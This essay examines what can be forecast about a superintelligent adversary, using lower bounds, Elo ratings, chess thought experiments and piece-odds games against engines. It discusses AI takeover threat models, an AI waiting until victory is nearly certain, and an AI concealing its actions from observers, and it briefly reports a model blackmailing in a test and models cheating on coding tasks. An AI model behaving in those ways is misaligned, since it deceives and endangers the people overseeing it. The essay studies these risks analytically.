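# Lower bounds and predictions: what can be forecast about a superintelligent adversary

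## What is the difference between what an adversary could do and what it will do?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including persuasion and long-term strategy as well as mathematics and chess. Haggstrom (2017) similarly defines it as machines that vastly exceed current human capabilities in general intelligence, "including cross-domain prediction, planning and optimization". AI safety researchers try to work out what such a system could do if it acted against human interests. They are at a disadvantage because a better planner would find options that they would miss.

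Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematics professor, ran into the same difficulty in his fiction. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with surgically enhanced, human-level intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. The natural sequel would have followed the first human to receive such an enhancement, but Vinge never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of this appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI systems safe. He concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also suggested waiting until the character is senile, an option Campbell had not mentioned.

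Vinge came to think that the problem extended beyond fiction. In an interview with *Lightspeed*, he said that Mark Twain could understand the twenty-first century after a day or two of explanation, but no amount of explanation would help a goldfish. He thought that people today would be like the goldfish in a world shaped by superhuman minds. A friend in robotics objected that such a world would remain intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence rose along with it. The objection seems right, and it implies that the limit on forecasting depends on the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the mind in question.

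The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized Vinge's lesson as the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be that smart to know in detail how such a character would think. Arbital lists some partial workarounds, such as planting useful resources in early chapters, picking only puzzles the character can solve, or deciding that a brilliant-sounding plan succeeds. The last also matters outside fiction, since anyone who writes a story about an AI takeover decides which of the AI's plans work.

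Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. This leaves open whether an outsider can predict the minimum the smarter agent could accomplish, or who would win a contest against it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* expressly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds better than their own.

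### Three kinds of claim

A lower bound on capability is a claim that a system can do at least this much. An outcome forecast assigns a probability to how a contest or process ends. A path forecast assigns a probability to the particular steps leading to that end.

A household thermostat illustrates the difference between a lower bound, an outcome forecast and a path forecast. The example is adapted from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). "This heating can bring the living room to at least 20 °C on a freezing night" is a lower bound, which the householder can support by recalling that the heating did so last January. "The living room will be at about 20 °C at midnight" is an outcome forecast. "The boiler will fire at 22:10, run for eleven minutes and fire again at 22:40" is a path forecast. The commenter observed that someone who knows the thermostat's setting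 can predict the temperature indefinitely but cannot say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

Each claim can be true while another is false. If the family has gone on holiday and turned the thermostat down, the lower bound still holds but the outcome forecast fails. If twenty guests arrive, the room may still be at 20 °C at midnight even though the boiler doesn't fire at 22:10.

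Path forecasts are the hardest of the three to get right, partly because of arithmetic. Many sequences of boiler firings end with the room at 20 °C, and the probability of that ending is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences, so no single sequence can be more probable than the ending. If a thousand equally likely sequences together make the ending 95 per cent likely, each has a probability of 0.095 per cent. The gap is wider with a smarter agent because the forecaster knows less about which moves it will make. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of such an agent's actions while being more sure of their result.

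The same division applies to an adversary. "A superintelligence could shut down a national power grid" is a lower bound. "If a superintelligence fought humanity, humanity would lose" is an outcome forecast. "It would begin by copying itself to rented servers" is a path forecast. Each claim needs different evidence, so a reader who mistakes either of the first two for a path forecast will ask for the wrong kind.

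### One example against every strategy

The reasoning behind a lower bound is short enough to write down. Let S be the set of strategies that an agent is able to find and carry out, and let V(s) be how well a strategy s serves the agent's goal. The best result the agent can achieve, V*, is the largest value of V(s) over all the strategies in S. If a particular strategy a belongs to S, then

V* ≥ V(a).

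The agent may never use strategy a. If it knows a better one, V* is higher than V(a). The lower bound holds even if the agent doesn't find a, as long as it can find something at least as good. If a strategy's result depends on chance, V(a) is its average result or success rate. For example, if a plan works six times in ten, the agent can reach its goal at least that often.

A strategy devised by a human analyst sets a lower bound on what an agent could achieve if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to find that strategy or one equally good. This is usually easy to grant for a superintelligence, because a system that plans far better than the analyst should be able to find a plan the analyst devised in an afternoon, provided that it has the same information. Second, the strategy must work, and the analyst can be wrong about the chemistry, the security of a network or the reliability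 of a human accomplice. If the strategy would fail, it doesn't support the bound.

Examples differ in strength. The human brain is a very strong one, since it shows that matter can be arranged to think at least as well as people do. Haggstrom also argues that evolution cannot plausibly have come near the greatest possible intelligence when it produced the brain, so some arrangements of matter would be vastly more intelligent. This further claim is an inference, since there is no known example of such an arrangement.

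Yudkowsky makes a comparable inference about speed in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The fastest neurons observed fire about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest nerve fibres conduct signals at 150 metres per second, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, dissipates more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum for an irreversible computation at room temperature. Yudkowsky concludes that a brain could physically compute a million times as fast as a human one without being smaller or colder. Such a brain would complete a subjective year of thought every 31 seconds. The human brain's distance from these physical limits is good reason to think that faster brains are possible, but it supports a weaker lower bound than a design for such a brain would.

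An upper bound is a claim that a system cannot exceed a given limit. To establish that V* is no greater than some value c, an analyst has to show that V(s) ≤ c for every strategy s in S, including those nobody has thought of. In the thermostat case, one cold night is enough to show that a household can heat its living room to 20 °C. Showing that it could never heat the room above 30 °C is harder, because someone would have to rule out every other source of heat, such as an open oven, a hired industrial heater, forty guests or an indoor fire.

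Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter argues that anyone who says nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine, draw useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon is generalising over every approach that anyone will ever devise, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". He adds that people in 1900 who tried to set limits on a far-future civilisation would have ruled out some feats, such as turning lead into gold, that their successors accomplished before the century ended. He was arguing against people who declared it impossible to build a friendly AI, one with reliably good motives, and he thought they had no right to rule out every possible design.

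A critic who finds the flaw in one proposed strategy has removed one support for a lower bound on what the agent could do, but has not shown that the agent is weak, because other strategies remain. Showing weakness requires an argument that covers all strategies at once, such as one from a physical law or a mathematical proof. Establishing a lower bound requires someone to produce a strategy that works, and the possibility that a superintelligence might think of one is not enough.

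### From capability to the probability of harm

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how likely it is to attempt something it can do. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic calls the mistake of confusing the two the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes, but this leaves out the premise that the superintelligence would want to make them.

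Optimists and pessimists can both commit this fallacy. One of Yudkowsky's examples goes from "an AI could wipe out humanity" to "we should not build it", and another from "an AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives" to "we should". Both arguments depend on the unstated assumption that the AI would choose to do these things. He considers the distinction between capability and motive useful, though somewhat anthropomorphic because it presupposes a mind in which motives are a separable part.

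For a harm that a system brings about by its own action, the step from capability to probability can be set out as a product of three factors:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries).

Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent confident that some future system would be able to take over a country's power grid. She puts the chance that it would try at 20 per cent, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 80 per cent. The probability of a takeover is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about one in seven. In this illustrative case, resolving her doubt about the system's ability would change the result much less than a large revision to the chance of an attempt. If new evidence made her certain that the system had the ability, the probability would rise only to 0.16. If she instead revised the chance of an attempt to 2 per cent, the probability would fall to 0.0144, and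 if she revised it to 90 per cent, the probability would rise to 0.648.

The probability that a system deliberately causes a catastrophe is the probability that it tries multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries, so it can't exceed either one. Proving that a system could cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't set a minimum probability that it will, because the chance that it tries could be close to zero. A firm upper bound on its ability, however, would limit the risk whatever its goals. This explains much of the interest in upper bounds, although they are hard to establish.

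The factors are conditional on one another, so estimating them as if they were unrelated will give the wrong answer. For example, a system that can judge its own chances may wait until it is nearly sure to win, which would make attempts rare and mostly successful. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects an AI with bad goals to do this, as he wrote in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website. "Tries" means that the system attempts the course of action, whether or not harm is the purpose. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI could destroy people because it had another use for the matter they are made of. The product leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by humans, which would add to the total. It also describes one system on one occasion, so the overall figure would be higher for many systems with many opportunities.

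People can agree about what is possible and still disagree sharply about what will happen. Haggstrom describes a dispute with two colleagues who accepted that superintelligent machines are possible in principle but were annoyed by the suggestion that someone might create one within a century or so. Further argument about what is physically possible would not have settled the dispute.

Yudkowsky has relied on these distinctions for many years. In the 2008 chapter, he sketches one way a very fast AI could gain physical power, then warns that this is only the scenario he could think of and that a faster mind might find a better way. In the 2022 list at MIRI, he calls his usual example, which involves nanotechnology, a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It,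 Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares write that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction", and that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it because many paths lead to the same outcome.

These disclaimers apply only to the path. The title of the 2025 book very confidently forecasts an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assert that the events of the book's story are likely to happen in that order, so a critic who calls the sequence unlikely is not disputing their claim. A critic who shows that a step in the story is physically impossible has a stronger objection, because the story then no longer supports a lower bound, though another story might. The forecast in the title also depends on what a superintelligence would try to do and whether anyone could stop it, and examples of what it could do are not enough to establish either.

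## How can anyone predict the winner without predicting the moves?

A person who barely plays chess can have good reason to believe that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, is a better player than some other grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what such a belief means, and imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess that each man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself can find, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both.

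Because he believes Kasparov is better, he expects the game to end in a win for Kasparov. A vast number of final positions would count as a win, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would not, so his prediction can turn out to be false. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. One spectator might give Kasparov a 70 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of drawing and a 10 per cent chance of losing, while another thinks the players are equal. If a draw counts as half a point, the first spectator expects Kasparov to score about 80 points in a hundred games and the second expects about 50. A long match would show whose estimate was closer, even if neither spectator could predict a single move.

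Yudkowsky's other example is a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns the friend at the wheel will make, but is confident of reaching the airport and would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different district. Most forecasting instead works step by step, as when an astronomer predicts the positions of the planets by running a model of the solar system forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts on heads and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even. But the same shortcut also gives the face at every minute in between, whereas the passenger can predict only the destination. The passenger's prediction depends on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there and knowing the city. The friend's goal is easy to know, but an AI system's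 goal may not be.

### Putting numbers on the difference

Chess players measure relative strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The spectator who expects Kasparov to score 80 per cent is in effect giving him a lead of about 240 points. An expected score differs from a probability of winning because it includes draws. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

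Predicting the moves is far harder than predicting the winner. Suppose a spectator can guess the stronger player's next move one time in three, and the game lasts 40 moves. The chance of guessing all 40 is (1/3)^40, or about 8 × 10^−20. A spectator who guessed each move with 90 per cent accuracy would still get all 40 right only 1.5 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of getting them all right, the spectator would need 98.3 per cent accuracy on each move. These figures assume that the spectator sees the opponent's replies as the game goes on. Predicting both players' moves before the game would be harder still.

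The formula becomes unreliable when the lead is very large. An old edition of the handbook of the International Chess Federation, FIDE, describes it as a close approximation to the tables that the federation uses. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing an opponent rated 1900. FIDE's expected score for the grandmaster is exactly 100 per cent, whereas the formula gives 98.7 per cent. A win would leave the grandmaster's rating unchanged, and a draw would lower it by five points. The 100 per cent is a convention of the tables, since a grandmaster can fail to win such a game.

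Results alone would not easily show which figure is closer. If the grandmaster had a 1.3 per cent chance of losing each game and never drew, he would still win a hundred games in a row about 27 per cent of the time. A player who wins every game could be any distance ahead, so FIDE (2023) calls the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800. The federation has also struggled to decide how to handle large leads. Until the end of 2021 it treated any lead above 400 points as 400. A critic quoted in Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* counted four wordings of that rule in four years. Under the latest change, reported in Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, the full lead counts for players rated above 2650.

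Elo ratings show how a result can be nearly certain while the moves remain hard to predict, but they can't give the probability of winning a conflict with a superintelligence. They summarise the results of many games between players in the same pool, under the same rules and with equal starting pieces (games with missing pieces need separate treatment). Nobody has a comparable record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

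### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone can assign a probability to each of a player's possible moves and still have beliefs about the game that those probabilities don't express. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match.

On each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. Even a poor player can make these probabilities well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. With 20 legal moves, giving each one 5 per cent guarantees calibration. A second computer, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. In any given position, the spectator makes the same forecast for both computers' next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

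RandomBlue is weak because it has only the spectator's knowledge of chess and doesn't always use it. It sometimes plays the move that looks fifth best to the spectator, who would always play the one that looks best. If the spectator's forecasts give losing blunders a total probability of 5 per cent on each turn, RandomBlue will make at least one in 87 per cent of 40-move games.

A simplified position shows how the same forecast of a move can lead to opposite beliefs about the result. Suppose there are two moves. One is quiet and wins 60 per cent of the time. The other sacrifices the queen, and the spectator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it prepares a winning combination too deep for the spectator to see. The sacrifice wins 95 per cent of the time if the combination exists and 10 per cent if it doesn't. To isolate the effect of this move, assume that the same strong player finishes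 the game in every case.

Deep Blue can calculate whether the combination exists and sacrifices the queen only if it does. The spectator therefore gives the sacrifice a 10 per cent chance and the quiet move a 90 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities, without checking whether the combination exists.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sacrificing the queen | 10% | 10% |
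| Chance of winning, before the move | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| Chance that the combination exists, given a sacrifice | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, given a sacrifice | 95% | 18.5% |

If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the spectator's estimate of its chances rises from 63.5 to 95 per cent. If RandomBlue does the same, the estimate of its chances falls from 55.9 to 18.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10). The estimates move in opposite directions because only Deep Blue's choice depends on whether the combination exists, and a list of probabilities for the moves doesn't include that dependence.

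Arbital explains that the spectator's estimate changes because Deep Blue picks the move it estimates is most likely to win. If it plays an unexpected move, it has rated that move above the one the spectator expected. The expected move may have been worse than it looked, but more likely the unexpected move was much better than it looked.

All of this depends on the spectator's limited ability to calculate. The rules of chess already determine whether the combination works, so a spectator with unlimited time could work this out. Such a spectator would give Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 100 per cent, and RandomBlue would then play exactly as Deep Blue does. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. A stronger player knows more about where the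 possible games lead, so a weaker player learns something new about the position from its surprising moves.

A surprising move is evidence of a coming defeat only if the spectator already has reason to think the opponent is strong. Suppose a stranger, equally likely to be Deep Blue or RandomBlue, gives up the queen. Both players were equally likely to make that move, so the spectator still can't tell which one it is. The stranger's estimated chance of winning is about 57 per cent, halfway between Deep Blue's 95 and RandomBlue's 18.5. To tell them apart, the spectator would have to see how the sacrifice turned out or know the stranger's past results.

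### Proving who wins without finding the moves

In some games, mathematicians can prove which player has a winning strategy without finding the strategy. In Chomp, for example, two players, Ann and Ben, share a rectangular chocolate bar whose bottom-left square is poisoned. Ann goes first. On each turn, a player chooses a remaining square and eats it, along with every remaining square that is neither below it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

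The game always ends and can't end in a draw, so either Ann or Ben must have a winning strategy. Suppose Ben does. Then he has a winning reply to every opening, including the one where Ann eats only the top-right square. Any bite he replies with would also have taken the top-right square if it had still been there. Ann could therefore have opened with that bite herself and left Ben in the losing position he was supposed to leave her in. This is a contradiction, so Ann must have a winning strategy on any bar with more than one square.

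This is a strategy-stealing argument, and it doesn't reveal Ann's winning first move. Eating the top-right square may well lose. On a square bar, Ann can win by choosing the square diagonally next to the poison and then copying Ben's bites on the opposite arm, but mathematicians have no general rule for other rectangles. John Nash used strategy-stealing to show that the first player also has a winning strategy in Hex, where players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The argument works there because Hex can't end in a draw either and an extra stone never hurts its owner.

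These proofs show that it is possible to know who can win without knowing how. But they apply only to perfect play, and a beginner who moves first at Chomp will often lose to an expert. A forecast about imperfect players needs evidence of their relative skill, such as past results.

### What Vinge's Principle rules out

The argument for Vinge's Principle is that a person who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves, and so play at least as well as Deep Blue. In Arbital's version, anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

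A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's move by working through its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second. A person who took one second over each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The objection shows that the principle needs a time limit, because it concerns what a forecaster can work out before the move happens. Someone who could do the calculations fast enough could also play as well as Deep Blue, as the principle implies.

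Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns the same idea into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works best against someone who claims to predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, in any situation, by thinking alone. It shows that such a person must get at least one decision wrong, which is compatible with predicting 999 out of every 1,000 correctly. It also doesn't cover a person who has other information. If a system announces its next move and then makes it, anyone can predict that move from the announcement without being as intelligent as the system.

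Tic-tac-toe is an exception because it is simple enough for people to know perfect play. An adult who knows the game can always force at least a draw, however intelligent the opponent. Arbital allows for such exceptions in very simple, closed domains. An observer may still not know which of several equally good moves a perfect player will choose, but none of them can beat correct replies.

Individual moves can also be predictable in games too complicated for perfect play. If Kasparov is in check and has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict it. A weak player can also be fairly sure that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. A superintelligence might face similarly constrained choices, for example if only one available power supply could keep its hardware running. Vinge's Principle is about predicting exact moves in general, so it doesn't rule out these cases.

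Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance and that people can usually anticipate a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could make sure that every move it played was legal. It is much harder to say whether engineers can guarantee anything comparable about a superintelligence, and the proof doesn't settle that question.

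### How the level of detail matters

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally describes how a system's results can be predictable even when its behaviour is not. It distinguishes a system's output from its "validity", a measurable indicator of how well things turned out, such as accuracy, safety or a game score. In one example, a self-driving car is about to set off for the mountains in rain and fog. The car can choose its own route and driving style, and the passengers want to know whether it will arrive safely. A separate program could estimate this from the weather, the traffic and the car's condition without predicting any of the turns.

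The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor in a given family can achieve with a limited budget of computing power, data or other resources. The same result can therefore be predictable for one forecaster and unpredictable for another. The researchers illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. A passenger who knew only the average would have no reason to prefer one car to another. But one car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula with a single input predicts either of them well. Two of the other cars have no such simple pattern.

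The paper suggests measuring error with a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If a system succeeds with probability p and the forecaster can learn nothing beyond that, the best possible average error is

p × (1 − p).

For a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, this error is 0.21. For a chess game, ignoring draws, it is 0.25 between equals, about 0.08 when one player is rated 400 points higher, and about 0.01 when the gap is 800 points. For a system that always achieves the best possible result, the error is zero, because a forecaster can predict success every time.

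The prediction error is also close to zero for a system that nearly always fails. As a chess program improves from 800 points behind its opponent to level with it, the result gets harder to predict, then easier again once the program pulls ahead. Vingean uncertainty about a contest therefore applies to an adversary that is well ahead. A conflict between humanity and an AI system of roughly equal strength would be the hardest to predict.

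A forecast can also cover one journey or many, and the next minute or the next decade. The paper notes that forecasters find long-range trends at larger scales, such as the total computing power that AI uses, and it allows for predictions about systems that don't yet exist. A forecast about superintelligence has a long horizon and concerns a system that nobody has built, so there are no earlier results from that system to train or test a predictor on. The paper's indicators also mostly describe what users want, but an adversary's success might mean that users don't get what they want. A forecast that the adversary will get what it wants is useful only to someone who knows what that is.

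### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares apply these ideas to superintelligence in their 2025 book by dividing predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". The book's online supplement also uses these terms in its first part, *Resources for Introduction*. Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's main illustrations. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes after an ice cube falls into a glass of hot water, but the ice cube will almost certainly melt. Nobody knows which numbers a person will choose for a lottery ticket, or which will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning the jackpot.

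In the book, predicting that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is a very easy call, while predicting how it would do so is a hard one. Quirk's list of the book's other easy calls includes a 1975 forecast that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, a 2006 forecast that a superintelligence would be able to predict how some proteins fold, and the claim that superhuman AI will cause human extinction.

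The ice cube predictably melts because almost every possible arrangement of its molecules is a melted one, and the lottery ticket predictably loses because almost every draw makes it a loser. Nothing is aiming at either result. The drive to the airport is predictable for a different reason. Most random sequences of turns would not take the car there, but the passenger expects to arrive because the driver is choosing turns that lead there and will find another route if a road is closed. The forecast that a superintelligence would win a conflict resembles the drive more than the ice cube, so it depends on the superintelligence's ability and goals, and it doesn't inherit the near certainty that physics gives to the melting of ice.

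Quirk also objects that the comparison with physics suggests a "natural law" level of confidence. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, and he thinks even a 10 per cent probability is reason enough not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail. They give the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone told about the crash would have expected her to die.

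### Can the future be both unknowable and known?

Yudkowsky's position can look inconsistent, because if people can't understand what a superintelligence would do, they seem to have no basis for forecasting how a conflict with it would end. Vinge's language encourages this objection. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

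Other writers doubted that a future with superintelligence was completely unpredictable. Yampolskiy quotes a reply to Vinge in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom predicts this large-scale result without describing the spacecraft. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions were possible, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

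Some systems with no intelligence also have overall patterns that can be predicted even when the details cannot. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to simple rules. In some of these grids, the only way to find the exact future state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of some of them still followed simpler rules that could be used for prediction.

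The objection has more force against someone who claims complete ignorance. The airport passenger doesn't know the route but does know that the driver wants to reach the airport and can. A passenger who knew nothing about the driver's intentions would have no reason to expect to arrive there. Similarly, someone who says that a superintelligence's aims are unknowable can't treat extinction as certain without a further argument, for example that most of the aims it might have would be fatal to humans.

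### Should a forecast of the end also give forecasts along the way?

Critics of Yudkowsky also object that people who can predict how something ends can usually predict some of what happens along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. An epidemiologist who forecasts the number of infections five months into an outbreak will also have a figure for the second month. If those earlier predictions fail, other people can reject the model before the final prediction can be tested.

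Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a version of this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent systems. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives a practical reason to take it seriously. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions and adjusting, which they can rarely do when questions take many years to resolve.

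One reply is that the asteroid is the wrong comparison. The astronomer predicts the impact by calculating the asteroid's positions along the way, whereas the airport passenger predicts the destination from the driver's goal and ability, without knowing the turns. Some physical outcomes can also be predicted without knowing the details. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, although nobody can predict exactly when.

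But some forecasts are possible along the way. The radioactive atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one minute and a 75 per cent chance within two, and a physicist can check both figures on a large number of atoms. The passenger can expect the car to be generally closer to the airport after half an hour, even if one-way streets sometimes take it further away. It is reasonable to ask for forecasts this coarse, because they don't require knowing the path.

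After each move, a chess program can calculate an evaluation, a number that shows who is ahead and by how much. Someone who expects Stockfish to beat an amateur can't predict Stockfish's twentieth move, but can make the coarser prediction that the evaluation will usually favour Stockfish by then. If the amateur were still level after twenty moves in game after game, they would have to reconsider their expectation long before the last game ended.

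Confidence in the result also limits how the forecaster's probabilities should change. Suppose she gives the amateur a 1 per cent chance, updates that figure after every move and is well calibrated. The figure should reach 50 per cent in at most 2 per cent of games. If it did so more often, the amateur would win about half of those games, which is more than 1 per cent of all games. By the same reasoning, a person who is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would end in catastrophe should see at most a 10 per cent chance that future evidence will bring them down to even odds. Large surprises in the hopeful direction should be rare, and a run of them would suggest that the original confidence was too high.

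Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have already had surprises of this kind, because they anticipated neither the rise of language models nor how easily developers would get systems with today's language and reasoning abilities to behave in a friendly way. How much this should count against the theory depends on what the theory implied beforehand. If it implied that such systems were unlikely to be friendly, their friendly behaviour is evidence against it. If it implied nothing either way, neither good nor bad behaviour is evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour as support, including blackmail by a model in a test and cheating on coding tasks, so they should also accept good behaviour as evidence.

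The chess evaluation is a weaker answer to the objection when the opponent is a superintelligence than when it is Stockfish. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the program that calculates the evaluation is usually much stronger than the amateur. A weak player who judged the game by counting pieces would think Deep Blue was losing when it gave up its queen. People watching a superintelligence might judge as poorly as that weak player, and the superintelligence might also conceal what it was doing. Their evaluation could then look level until shortly before the end.

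If the final conflict might come without warning, it is less reasonable to demand intermediate forecasts about the conflict itself. Forecasters should still make some intermediate forecasts, because their prediction also depends on claims that people can test earlier. Researchers can check whether more capable AI systems beat people more reliably in complicated settings, and whether systems trained with current methods pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. A forecaster who expects no warning needs this evidence even more.

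## How large a handicap can a stronger player overcome?

When two chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one often starts without a knight, a rook or a queen, which is called giving odds. Odds games show how much extra material it takes to make up for a lack of skill. This matters for forecasts about superintelligence because people would control almost all of the power stations, factories and weapons at the start of a conflict.

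Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A full set without the king is worth 39 points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that the details of the fight don't matter because the weaker side should expect to lose. An amateur rated about 1100 tested how many pieces the stronger side would have to start without for that to change. He played Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him about one win in 1.3 million games. He thought his real chance was lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

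He removed pieces from Stockfish's side on Lichess, a free chess website, and played against its strongest setting.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few | Lost every game |
| Rook | About 50 | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | Four described | Won about 50% |
| Queen | 10 | Won about 90% |

At queen odds, he avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

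A missing rook was much harder to exploit than two missing bishops, although the two handicaps nominally differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and usually enters the game late, so the amateur was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. By the time his extra rook could be brought into play, Stockfish had usually made up most of its deficit.

He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources beats any advantage in intelligence, so a superhuman AI's victory over humanity is not obvious. Miles's argument would also imply that Stockfish should beat an amateur at queen odds, but Stockfish had lost nine games out of ten.

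The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps develop chess engines, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of roughly International Master strength (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway.

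### Engines built to play from behind

Stockfish's developers did not design it to play without a queen. In early 2024, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, began adapting it for odds games. They started with an ordinary version and used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength without a queen at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid rating scale.

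The developers then trained a neural network specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games, in which the original Leela, missing a knight, played an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at knight odds, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Each player started with 15 minutes and gained ten seconds per move. The engine Komodo Dragon had previously won only three of 21 official games against grandmasters at the same handicap.

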